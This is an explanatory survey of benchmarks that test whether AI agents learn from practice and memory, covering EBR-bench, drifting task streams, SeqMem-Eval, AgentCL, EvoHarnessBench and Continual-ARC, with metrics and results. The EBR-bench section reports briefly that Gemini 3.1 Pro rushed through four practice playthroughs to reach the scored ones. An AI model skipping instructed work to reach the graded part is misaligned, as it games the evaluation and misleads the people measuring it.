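When EBR-bench launched in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models had the rulebook and a database of cards, and their instructions encouraged them to take notes, learn from mistakes and aim for a high score on the last fifth of their playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but did so from the start.

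| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per in-game day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also tried few strategies. The basic choices allow 32 types of deck, but each model used its most common type in between 50% and 100% of its practice playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the scored ones.

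The models wrote poor notes, but they apparently also had trouble turning general advice into good play, which better notes of their own might not have solved. When Epoch AI gave them all the advice that one experienced player could think of, their scores rose by just 2 to 3.5 objectives but stayed far below the expert's 20. A later guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more.

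These first results came from one to three runs per model. They were enough to show that no model improved dramatically, but noise could have hidden a gain of one or two objectives.

### How Epoch AI measures learning

The method has since changed several times. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current version, in which a model has eight practice playthroughs followed by two scored ones. The model's main score is the better of those two, and Epoch AI repeats the whole process five times for each model. The game produces so much text that the software condenses the context several times per playthrough. Specific lessons carry forward only through these summaries and the model's own notes, so EBR-bench does not test the full-context approach that did well in Continual Learning Bench.

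The main score combines skill with learning, as normalised reward does. To isolate learning, Epoch AI also runs each model for only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible at once. The learning score is the ten-playthrough result minus the two-playthrough result:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{best of the last 2 out of 10} - \text{best of 2 with no practice}$$

The learning score resembles gain, but its baseline isn't fully stateless, because a model can use notes from its first playthrough in its second. The score may therefore miss whatever a model learns most quickly. Taking the better of two results raises both numbers in the subtraction, so it shouldn't by itself make a model appear to learn.

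In July and August 2026, Epoch AI also recruited 15 people from its benchmark team's personal and professional networks, and the published data include 13 of them. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to play through a text interface for up to 60 hours. The best of them reached all 21 objectives. The participants had varying experience with games, including this one, so their average doesn't represent beginners.

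Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the first version of EBR-bench in July. It praised the game as a test but concluded only that the benchmark "may measure continual learning". It found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It recommended making models reorganize their notes regularly, giving them more playthroughs and warning them before the software condensed their context. Epoch AI did not adopt these changes, partly because it regards keeping good notes as one of the abilities under test. It tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect and cost a lot.

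The point at which the software condenses the context can affect scores as much as practice does. When this happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the model's context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A learning score therefore applies to a model with a particular harness and settings, and the same model could seem to learn better or worse with others.

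### From no improvement to several objectives

In July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. Five objectives are almost a quarter of the maximum, and more than the launch version of the expert's advice had added for any model. Epoch AI links the change since July to better notes.

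GPT-6 Astra raised scores in another way, by exploiting a single card that let it bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue management. It achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts with the card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing the researcher's reports. Epoch AI has banned the card since September 2026 so that the benchmark measures a broader range of skills.

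The ban is defensible, but finding a powerful card and working out how to use it is also a kind of learning, and the best human player had relied on the same card. Astra's perfect score after eight practice playthroughs doesn't settle whether it learned this through practice, because a model might identify the card's potential when it first reads the card database. Epoch AI reports that even with the ban, leading models now score above the median human on average and sometimes match the best human.

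More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That seems to be a stricter standard than in the October results, where Opus 5.5's five objectives came from only one setting.

The comparison with people is inexact. A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measures people's improvement by subtracting the score on their first two playthroughs from the score on their last two. Those first playthroughs didn't count towards the result, and some players may have used them to explore, which would make their later improvement look larger. Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that people made an earnest effort from the start, so the bias is probably small. Any such bias would make the models look like worse learners, compared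 with people, than they are.

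## What agents forget when the stream changes subject

An agent with frozen weights can still forget, because its behaviour also depends on its prompt, its stored notes and its tools. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that these keep changing as the agent compresses its history, searches a growing store and revises facts.

To detect such forgetting, a tester has to go back to the old tasks, which Continual Learning Bench doesn't do systematically.

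### Three methods on four drifting streams

Chen and colleagues built four streams from three existing sets of agent tasks. In BIRD, the agent answers questions by querying a database. In BFCL, it carries out a user's requests, such as booking travel, by calling functions. In ScienceWorld, it does science experiments in a simulated world that it explores through text.

| Drift | Order of the blocks | What changes |
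|---|---|---|
| Topic | BIRD databases on Formula 1, a coding community and thrombosis | The tables and their conventions |
| Workflow | BFCL-Miss, BFCL-Base | Whether the agent should ask the user for details |
| Domain | ScienceWorld, BFCL-Base, Formula 1 database | The whole environment and the possible actions |
| Compound | Coding database, Formula 1 database, BFCL-Miss, BFCL-Base | Topic, then domain, then workflow |

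Each block has 50 training tasks. After each task, the agent is told only whether it succeeded. It isn't told where a block ends or that the stream will change. After every block, the researchers save the harness and test it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds the agent hasn't reached yet.

The agents all use Gemini 3.6 Flash and differ in how they learn. ReasoningBank turns each finished task into a memory and adds the most similar memory to the prompt for a new task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every task. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code. Meta-Harness keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on the current kind of task.

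Let $A[t,k]$ be the accuracy on task group $k$ after $t$ training tasks, and $B_k$ the accuracy with the starting harness. The group's block ends at $\tau_k$ and the stream ends at $T$. In this notation, plasticity is

$$P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(A[\tau_k,k]-B_k\bigr)$$

Stability combines interference $I_k$, over the $M_k$ checkpoints before the group's block, with forgetting $F_k$ after it:

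$$I_k = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{t\ \text{before block}\ k}\max\bigl(0,\,B_k-A[t,k]\bigr), \qquad F_k = \max\bigl(0,\,A[\tau_k,k]-A[T,k]\bigr)$$

The stability score is then

$$S = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(I_k+F_k)$$

### A lesson learned and then reversed

BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base use the same functions but reward opposite behaviour. In BFCL-Miss, the user leaves out something the agent needs, such as the date of a flight, and the agent should ask for it. In BFCL-Base, the user supplies everything, and an unnecessary question lowers the agent's score. GEPA trained on BFCL-Miss first.

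| GEPA's accuracy (%) | At the start | After the BFCL-Miss block | After the BFCL-Base block |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-Miss | 53.8 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| BFCL-Base | 77.3 | 78.6 | 83.8 |

*Calculated from the published gains and averages.*

On BFCL-Miss, GEPA gained 15.5 points, then lost 13.0 during the next block, for a net gain of 2.5. It gained 6.5 points on BFCL-Base, so its plasticity for the stream is (15.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 11.0. There was no interference, and BFCL-Base was the last block, so its score could not decline afterwards. Stability is therefore -13.0 / 2 = -6.5. The average gain at the end of the stream is (2.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 4.5.

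The agent's behaviour changed along with the scores. Before training, agents asked for the missing detail in about 5% of BFCL-Miss attempts. After the first block, GEPA's agent asked in 29.8% of attempts. During the second block, GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions to favour immediate action, and the rate fell to 11.2%.

The three methods had similar average gains on this stream, with 4.5 points each for ReasoningBank and GEPA and 4.8 for Meta-Harness. But Meta-Harness kept everything it had learned about BFCL-Miss while ending two points below its starting score on BFCL-Base.

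The compound stream contains the same two blocks in the same order, but they follow two blocks of database work. Its results on which method forgets were very different.

| Method | Workflow stream: gain on BFCL-Miss, then loss | Compound stream: gain on BFCL-Miss, then loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 12.5, then 8.0 | 5.0, then 1.2 |
| GEPA | 15.5, then 13.0 | 14.0, then 2.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 9.5, then none | 13.8, then 10.2 |

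GEPA kept nearly all of its gain the second time, but Meta-Harness lost most of its gain. In the compound stream, Meta-Harness had written a rule against guessing into its prompt, memory and skill files, and a single later edit overwrote all three. How much an agent forgets therefore depends heavily on which edits it happens to make, so one run per stream is weak evidence that one method forgets more than another.

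### Plasticity and stability across the streams

| Average over the four streams, in points | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at the end of the stream | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Gain averaged over all checkpoints | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Stability | -1.9 | -4.3 | -2.1 |

All three methods ended ahead of the starting harness on average, although GEPA and Meta-Harness ended slightly behind on topic drift. GEPA learned the most but also forgot the most. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity, and the two measures have a correlation of about -0.7 over the 12 combinations of method and stream. But Meta-Harness scored lower than ReasoningBank on both, so a less stable method doesn't always learn more.

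The formulas also produce some of the correlation between plasticity and forgetting. The score at the end of a group's block counts towards plasticity and is the baseline for measuring forgetting, so a lucky result at that checkpoint raises both.

In the domain stream, ReasoningBank retrieved only ScienceWorld memories for ScienceWorld tasks, and it stored no new ones after the ScienceWorld block. The model should therefore have received the same memories at each later checkpoint, yet its gain rose from 1.9 points to 5.3, which suggests how much results can vary by chance. Differences of about three points are weak evidence at this scale, including the gap in stability between ReasoningBank and Meta-Harness. The losses of 8 to 13 points on BFCL-Miss are much harder to attribute to chance.

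### Edits to a shared prompt

GEPA keeps its advice for every subject in a single strategy section. In the topic stream, GEPA was 7.5 points ahead on the Formula 1 database after the Formula 1 block, 3.5 points ahead after the next block and 2.0 points behind at the end. Over the same period, the share of the strategy text that came from the Formula 1 block fell from 100% to 40%.

Advice can shrink as a share of the text without any of it being lost. In the domain stream, the ScienceWorld rules fell to 57% of the text only because GEPA added sections on other subjects. GEPA kept all six ScienceWorld sections word for word, and performance on ScienceWorld didn't decline.

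The compound stream has a clearer case of deletion. When BFCL tasks began, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end of the stream, it had lost its four-point gain on the Formula 1 database. But it kept six of the seven points it had gained on the coding database, even though the same edit condensed those rules too. Condensing is therefore risky, but how much performance it loses depends on which details the tasks needed.

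A shared prompt can also harm performance on tasks the agent has never tried. After the two database blocks in the compound stream, the BFCL-Miss score was 6.8 points below its starting level with GEPA and 4.8 points below with Meta-Harness. By then, both prompts included instructions to explore the data and test commands. These instructions suit database queries, but they encouraged the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user.

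Researchers who retrain weights often reduce forgetting by mixing old tasks with new ones. Chen and colleagues tried this by presenting the compound stream's four kinds of task in random order. GEPA's gain at the end of the stream fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because rules for all four subjects now had to share the limited space in the prompt throughout. The other methods' gains changed by about a point or less, with ReasoningBank's falling from 2.8 to 2.3 and Meta-Harness's rising from 0.8 to 1.9.

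Meta-Harness looked very stable on topic and workflow drift, scoring -0.3 and -0.5, mainly because it rejected at least half of its proposed edits. When the researchers made it accept the best candidate every time, stability fell to -3.1 and -5.5. It checks edits only on the current kind of task, so it protects old skills by accepting fewer edits.

Checking old tasks as well is the obvious improvement. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) found that successive rounds of optimization built on one another only when the process included a check for regressions.

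Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tried a gentler safeguard with EvoAgentX, a system that rewrites an agent's workflow after failures. They built a workflow on simple customer-service tasks, then had EvoAgentX revise it on complex ones. In one version, the optimizer also received reminders of the goals, output rules and precautions that had worked before. With GPT-5.1 as the optimizer, that version scored 52.8% on the simple tasks after the revisions, compared with 41.8% without the reminders. On the complex tasks, it scored 33.4% compared with 23.9%, but almost all of that difference came from retail.

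Protecting old behaviour didn't hinder new learning in this case. The unprotected workflow had accumulated so many validation steps that it rejected valid actions and stopped before finishing tasks it could have completed. Yu and colleagues also describe a size-limited skill library in which number theory skills gradually replaced geometry skills, much as new rules displaced old ones in GEPA's prompt.

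### Retrieving the wrong lesson

ReasoningBank stores each memory separately, so a new one doesn't overwrite an old one. This worked well when the subjects were far apart. In the domain stream, once the store held memories from a task's domain, the agent never retrieved one from another domain, and it forgot nothing.

ReasoningBank always retrieves something, even if nothing in the store is relevant. When an agent in the compound stream first faced a BFCL-Miss request, the memory in its prompt was always a reflection on database queries, and its score was up to 3.2 points below the starting level. Requiring a minimum similarity for retrieval might prevent some of these mistakes, but the right cutoff would be hard to choose because questions about different databases were barely more alike than questions from different domains.

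No similarity cutoff would separate BFCL-Miss from BFCL-Base, because requests from either group had an average similarity of about 0.84 to their closest match, whether that match came from their own group or the other. The groups differ in whether a request is missing a necessary detail, and two requests can otherwise be almost identical. By the end of both streams with these groups, 52% of BFCL-Miss tasks retrieved a memory from BFCL-Base, which usually encouraged the agent to act at once. Although the share of wrong retrievals was the same in both streams, the damage was 8.0 points in the workflow stream and 1.2 in the compound stream.

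### The same skill used everywhere or only where it belongs

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of limiting where an agent applies a lesson. In its benchmark, ProcStream-RSI, an agent repairs small programs over 12 rounds. The bugs belong to nine families, such as ordering and boundary conditions (for example, whether a range includes its last item), and some families return in later rounds.

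In each round, a model repairs four programs. The same model, given different instructions, then acts as an editor and uses the visible failures to propose a skill, which is a written instruction of 360 characters. A gate compares the old and new skills on other programs. It accepts the new skill only if it improves repairs in the current family of programs without worsening them in families from earlier rounds.

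In the first experiment, all eight streams began with boundary bugs. The gate accepted one skill in each stream, always in the first round, when there were no earlier families to check. Cheng and colleagues then held the skills and the repaired programs fixed and changed only which tasks received the new skill.

| Where the agent uses the accepted skill | Average score over the stream | Updates that lowered the next score |
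|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: it keeps the initial skill | 0.775 | none |
| On every task | 0.713 | 6 of 8 |
| Only on boundary bugs | 0.816 | 0 of 8 |

The skill raised the score on boundary bugs by 0.398. When the agent used it everywhere, the skill also lowered the score by 0.461 on a family labelled "missing" and by 0.234 on rotation bugs. Its usefulness therefore depended on how widely the agent applied it.

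The last row shows no harm partly because the other families keep their old instruction and so can't get worse. A larger experiment repeated the whole process on 27 streams in random order. The average was 0.848 with a separate skill for each family, 0.785 with one shared skill and 0.793 with no updates. Separate skills also allowed more learning, because the gate accepted 63 of them, compared with 12 for the shared design.

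This arrangement depends on knowing which family a task belongs to, and the benchmark supplied that label. When a trained program guessed the family instead, the average fell from 0.848 to 0.810. On a final test, deliberately giving each task the wrong family's skill produced a score of 0.686. The right family's skill scored 0.862 and the initial skill scored 0.764, so an agent that is unsure which family's skill applies would do better to use the initial one.

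The strict gate also never accepted a revision when a family came back after the agent had stored a skill for it, so the agent learned at most one lesson per family. A more lenient gate that checked only visible tests raised the final score from 0.862 to 0.953, although 11 of its 287 accepted updates lowered the next result.

The benefit may also be limited to weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.914 with both separate and shared skills and 0.909 with no updates, which is too close to tell apart. That model started with few failures to learn from, and the version with separate skills accepted only two updates.

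### Equal scores with different histories

The workflow stream showed that agents can reach nearly the same final score in different ways. To expose such cases, Dong and colleagues built SeqMem-Eval, a set of measures that testers can apply to any ordered dataset.

Online accuracy is the share of tasks that the system gets right as it works through the stream, updating its memory after each one. Held-out accuracy is its score on tasks that never enter the memory, tested repeatedly so that a trend is visible. Two further measures go back to old tasks after a chosen number of memory updates, which Dong and colleagues call the horizon. Let $a_i(t)$ be 1 if the system gets task $i$ right when it has made $t$ updates since first attempting it, and 0 otherwise. For a stream of $N$ tasks:

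$$\text{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{N-t}\sum_{i=1}^{N-t}\bigl(a_i(t)-a_i(0)\bigr)$$

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N-t}\sum_{i=1}^{N-t}\Bigl(\max_{s\le t}a_i(s)-a_i(t)\Bigr)$$

If a system gets a task wrong at first, right after 10 updates, and wrong again after 50, the task adds nothing to backward transfer at a horizon of 50 but counts as a full loss in forgetting. The fifth measure is token use and running time.

Dong and colleagues applied these measures to eight memory methods on six datasets. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on APIBench, where the model must choose and write the right call to a software library. ExpRecent shows the model its three latest tasks. DC-RS rewrites a "cheatsheet" before each answer, G-Memory organizes past tasks and insights in a graph, and ExpeL-MT extracts rules from successes and failures.

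| System | Online accuracy (%) | Final held-out accuracy (%) | Trend in held-out accuracy over the stream (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.5 | 67.8 | none |
| ExpRecent | 63.9 | 67.5 | -14.5 |
| DC-RS | 71.4 | 67.5 | +1.5 |
| G-Memory | 80.8 | 67.5 | -6.4 |
| ExpeL-MT | 82.0 | 73.3 | +7.2 |

ExpRecent, G-Memory and DC-RS ended with the same held-out accuracy, but the first two had declined over the stream while DC-RS had held steady. Within the stream, G-Memory was 17 points ahead of ExpRecent. Neither difference can be seen from final held-out accuracy alone. G-Memory's experience helped it with tasks in the stream but gave it no advantage over a model without memory on new tasks.

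ExpRecent declines for a different reason than G-Memory does. It keeps at most the three latest tasks, so it has no long-term store to damage, and its score depends on which tasks those are.

Online accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to memory. ExpeL-MT can try each task in the stream up to three times. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, its online accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 68.6% for the system without memory. On the held-out problems, both scored 67.5%. A version of ExpeL-MT limited to one try scored 73.4% online and 70.0% on the held-out problems, so most of ExpeL-MT's online advantage probably came from the extra attempts.

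Some of the apparent differences in how scores change over a run come from only three or four errors, which are little evidence of how a memory develops. With a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.7, four methods each scored 95.5% on the 132 programming problems of HumanEval, with six errors each. One of them, ExpRAG, which retrieves similar past tasks, made three of its errors in the first 13 problems, so its running score rose from 77% at that point to 95.5% at the end. Another, AWM, which stores reusable workflows, started without errors and then made four by problem 51.

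The tasks came in a fixed order, which further complicates the results. With Qwen3-8B, six of the eight methods had their lowest running score on HumanEval at the end of the stream, which suggests the later problems were harder. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to only one order of tasks and that repeating the experiments in several orders would be expensive.

In retests of old tasks, accuracy often rose by less than five points and sometimes fell, even at a horizon of one, when the system had just stored the same task and the feedback on it. The benefit didn't reliably grow with more experience. Forgetting generally increased with the horizon, but part of that increase is automatic, because the measure uses the best result from a larger number of retests.

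Methods with better results also tended to use more tokens. ExpRecent and ExpRAG used more than four times as many tokens as running without memory, ExpeL-MT 7.4 times, G-Memory about 13 times and DC-RS about 36 times. DC-RS performed no better overall than methods that used far fewer tokens.

### Twenty rules and a steam pipe

Dong and colleagues follow one held-out question, which the system never learns from, through the engineering stream. The question is how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe. ExpeL-MT keeps at most 20 rules. Early in the stream, when many questions were about heat, up to six of these rules concerned steam, enthalpy and similar topics. Later questions were about electrical engineering and communications, and rules on those subjects replaced the ones about heat.

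The model answered correctly at four of the five checkpoints where at least one rule about heat remained. It was wrong at all four checkpoints after the last of these rules was gone, and it began to use incorrect values for the properties of steam. The system kept retrieving relevant worked examples about condensing steam, and their similarity to the question increased, so search wasn't the cause.

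This is only one question, which the researchers chose because it illustrates the problem, and the model also got it wrong once when the store held six relevant rules. Even so, the example makes the mechanism clear. The system could not estimate which rules it would need again, so it tended to favor those about the latest subject.

### Streams in which earlier work is reusable

A stream can also fail to show differences between memories if its tasks have nothing in common, because even a good memory then holds nothing useful for later tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares compositional streams with naive ones. In a compositional stream, unlike a naive one, an early task is guaranteed to produce a solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow that later tasks can reuse. For instance, an agent might write a function that finds a median and later need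 medians for each group in a table.

MemoryArena also links its tasks, but it has no unlinked version for comparison. AgentCL covers coding, online research and language reasoning. The coding scores below come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*.

| System | Compositional stream (%) | Naive stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
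| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| ReAct, an agent without memory | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

In the naive stream, the memory systems score within about nine points of one another, and none beats the agent without memory. In the compositional stream, their scores span 27 points, and three systems score well above that agent. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test had 48 problems. If so, chance alone could explain the differences in the naive stream, but it is unlikely to explain the 22-point lead in the compositional stream.

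The memory systems also rank differently in the two streams. AWM is the best in the naive stream but the worst in the compositional one. A developer who tested only on unrelated tasks might discard MemProbe, which Shu and colleagues designed to store interactions, insights and skills while filtering out unreliable experience.

The compositional stream, though, specifically rewards finding and reusing earlier solutions. ExpRAG, which does little more than retrieve similar past tasks, came within about four points of MemProbe. On held-out coding problems, Shu and colleagues' best score was 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one. They report that gains on held-out tasks were often small and that memory sometimes made performance worse.

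### When the tools change instead of the tasks

In all of these streams, new tasks cause the change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) instead keeps the old tasks and expands what the agent has to work with. Its 17 streams contain 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam. Each stream begins with a core set of tools, skills or specialist agents the main agent can call on, and later stages add less common ones.

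In the benchmark's deployment mode, the agent carries no experience from one stage to the next. Its weights and memory stay the same, and it keeps all its tools. Scores on earlier tasks can still fall because the agent now has more options to choose from. In the worst case, adding specialist agents on Agents' Last Exam led to a backward transfer of -34.7%.

Salesforce Research suggests a different cause for each type of addition. More tools mean more possible actions at every step. An agent has to find a new skill and then use it, and additional agents add the work of deciding what to delegate and coordinating the results. The -34.7% figure is an extreme among many combinations, so it doesn't show how bad the problem usually is.

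In a second mode, the agent keeps what it has learned as the harness grows. This sometimes helped. For example, one method raised the EnterpriseOps-Gym score with added tools to 38.6%. But on Agents' Last Exam, most methods scored close to or below the agent that kept nothing. Methods that preserved old abilities often made worse use of the additions, so the tension between plasticity and stability appears here too.

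In real software, companies also remove, rename or replace tools. EvoHarnessBench only adds tools, so it doesn't test what an agent does when it has a note to use a tool that no longer exists.

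## Remembered answers, learned rules and general skill in Continual-ARC

A system may do better on a repeated task because it remembered the answer, learned the task's rule, or became better at such tasks in general. Most benchmarks don't separate these explanations. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, a system may outperform a stateless run by looking up old observations.

Lenton and colleagues built Continual-ARC, released in November 2026, to distinguish remembered answers, learned rules and general skill. Every task returns with a new question, so an old answer is useless, and the benchmark ends with a test on tasks the system has never seen. A system may keep notes, change its weights or do both, and is scored the same way in each case.

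### Puzzles, demonstrations and charges

The tasks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. One rule enlarges every cell into a block, and another lays out the grid and its three rotations as four quadrants. The solver sees a few demonstrations, each a pair of input and output grids, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting.

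ARC tests each rule once. Continual-ARC's main stream takes 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of ARC's three editions, and uses software to generate eight new instances of each, or 200 in all. The system also receives a label for the task, because the same grid can be a valid input under two rules. The labels change from run to run, which makes it harder to look up a published solution.

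Up to four tasks are active at a time. A task typically appears in a burst of about three instances, then is absent for a while as others replace it. New tasks keep arriving until about halfway through the stream. The median gap between two appearances of a task is five instances, and the longest is 141.

The system starts each instance with only the label and the input grid, and has a budget of 16 units. It can request up to eight demonstrations, each of which uses 1 unit. Each wrong answer also uses 1 unit, and the eighth wrong answer ends the instance. The only feedback on an answer is whether it is right. An unsolved instance counts as using the full budget however few demonstrations the system requested, so a system can't save units by failing instead of requesting demonstrations. A system that requests two demonstrations and gives two wrong answers before the right one uses 4 units,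 or 25% of the budget. If it fails the next instance, its average for the two is 62.5%.

### The share learned and the share saved

A strong model pays little even with no memory, so the charges alone don't measure learning. Lenton and colleagues therefore compare each system with its own stateless run. Let $U_0$ be the percentage of the budget that the stateless run uses over the stream, $U$ the percentage that the learner uses, and $U^*$ the percentage that a perfect memory would use. A perfect memory pays the same as the stateless run on its first visit to each task and nothing on later visits. The share learned is

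$$L = \frac{U_0-U}{U_0-U^*}$$

If the stateless run uses 60% of the budget, a perfect memory 15% and the learner 42%, a memory could save at most 45 percentage points. The learner saves 18, so $L$ = 18/45 = 0.4. A system that keeps nothing scores about 0, and one whose memory makes it worse scores below 0. The normalised gain in Continual Learning Bench also divides by the room for improvement, but its upper limit is the maximum possible score rather than the result of a perfect memory.

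After the stream, the researchers freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 instances each. The seen test has four new instances of each of the 25 tasks. The held-out test has 100 ARC puzzles that never appeared in the stream. Each test instance starts from the learner's state at the end of the stream, so nothing it learns from one test puzzle can help with another. The score on each test is the share saved:

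$$S = \frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

Some models may have seen the held-out puzzles during their original training, because the puzzles are public. The stateless run has the same advantage, so comparing against it largely cancels the effect.

The share saved is relative to how much of the budget the stateless run used, so a large share can be a small absolute saving. Reducing use from 2% of the budget to 1% gives a share of 0.5, while reducing it from 100% to 90% gives only 0.1.

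### Four learners on two tests

Suppose a stateless run spends 8 on every puzzle, with 3 going to demonstrations and 5 to wrong answers. Four idealized learners would then get these results.

| What the learner has gained from the stream | Cost on seen tasks | Cost on held-out tasks | Share saved, seen | Share saved, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A cache of demonstrations it has bought | 5 | 8 | 0.38 | 0 |
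| A working program for each task | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Better puzzle-solving in general | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cache saves money because the system never buys the same demonstrations twice, but the model still has to infer the rule on every visit. This makes the cache a useful control, because a memory system that saves less than the cache would have done better to keep the demonstrations it bought.

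The better solver's 0.5 on the seen test could equally come from an imperfect set of programs, so that test alone can't identify the better solver. On the held-out test, only the better solver saves anything.

### Caches, program libraries and harnesses

Lenton and colleagues first tested two simple memories on two open models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. One is the demonstration cache. With the other, the program library, the model also writes a Python program for each task. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the library saves it and runs it first when the task returns.

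They then tested prime-agent, a harness whose agent can save memories, functions and skills. According to the instructions, tasks would return with new inputs, every instance would start a new conversation, and demonstrations and wrong answers would cost money.

| Share saved on the seen test | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 [0.26, 0.51] | 0.44 [0.34, 0.57] |
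| Program library | 0.65 [0.46, 0.86] | 0.81 [0.59, 1.00] |
| prime-agent as shipped | -0.01 [-0.04, 0.03] | 0.12 [-0.03, 0.27] |
| prime-agent, asked to save liberally | 0.02 [-0.02, 0.07] | 0.26 [0.13, 0.39] |
| prime-agent, told what to store | 0.03 [-0.08, 0.13] | 0.74 [0.64, 0.84] |

*Brackets give 95% intervals over tasks.*

As shipped, prime-agent saved less than the cache with both models. Over three separate runs with GLM, it saved an average of 0.25 [0.17, 0.33], clearly above zero but half as much as the cache.

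*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that raw examples can help a model more than its own notes on them. On another stream of ARC-style puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% when it kept its past solutions unchanged and 43.2% when it had to keep rewriting them into lessons.

In the last row of the table, the agent receives expert guidance to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, save it and run it when the task returns. This guidance describes the same procedure that the program library follows. GLM's high score therefore shows that the harness can store and reuse a program, but people had already decided what to store.

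GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, gave similar results at high reasoning effort in three harnesses.

| Share saved on the seen test, GPT-6 Luna | As shipped | Asked to save liberally | Told what to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | -0.05 [-0.17, 0.04] | 0.42 [0.29, 0.55] | 0.72 [0.63, 0.82] |
| Hermes-Agent | 0.03 [-0.05, 0.10] | 0.18 [-0.01, 0.39] | 0.62 [0.45, 0.81] |
| OpenClaw | -0.04 [-0.12, 0.03] | 0.07 [-0.02, 0.17] | 0.64 [0.44, 0.82] |

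With the same model, the cache saved 0.51 and the program library 0.73.

Prime-agent and OpenClaw didn't run quite as shipped. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load, and OpenClaw's memory search couldn't connect to the outside service it needed. When the researchers fixed each problem in shorter tests, the results changed no more than chance would explain.

On held-out tasks, the caches and program libraries produced no measurable saving. No harness with GPT-6 Luna did either, after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. GLM in prime-agent as shipped is a partial exception. Its saving was 0.00 after the first run, but after three runs and many extra plays of the test, the estimate was 0.08 [0.03, 0.12], which is small but probably not zero.

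### The rule that arrived on 40 of 154 returns

GLM's result in prime-agent was modest because prime-agent usually did not show the model the rule it had saved for a returning task. By the end of the first stream, GLM had saved 106 memories, including a rule in words for each of the 25 tasks. But prime-agent selected which memories to display before the next task was known, and it showed at most six, all in shortened form. In 154 cases, a returning task already had a saved rule, but prime-agent displayed that rule in only 40 of them.

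| | Returns | Demonstrations bought | Budget used (%) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule shown | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6 | 40 |
| Rule not shown | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7 | 108 |
| Stateless run, all returns | 175 | 2.29 | 24.7 | not given |

When the rule didn't appear, GLM was only slightly more efficient than it was with no memory. It could have searched the memory store itself, but it searched or read the store on only 43 of the 154 returns.

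Prime-agent may have shown rules more often for easier tasks, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the difference is large, and choosing memories after the task label appears would be easy to test.

In terms of the four conditions in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, GLM's rules survived but often didn't reach the model. The other failures involved different conditions:

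- **Survival.** In prime-agent, an entry outlives its session only if the agent marks it as global. GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions.
- **Access.** When asked to save, GPT-6 Luna in OpenClaw wrote 84 notes at high effort, 50 of them named for a task. It read a note named for the current task on one of 131 returns.
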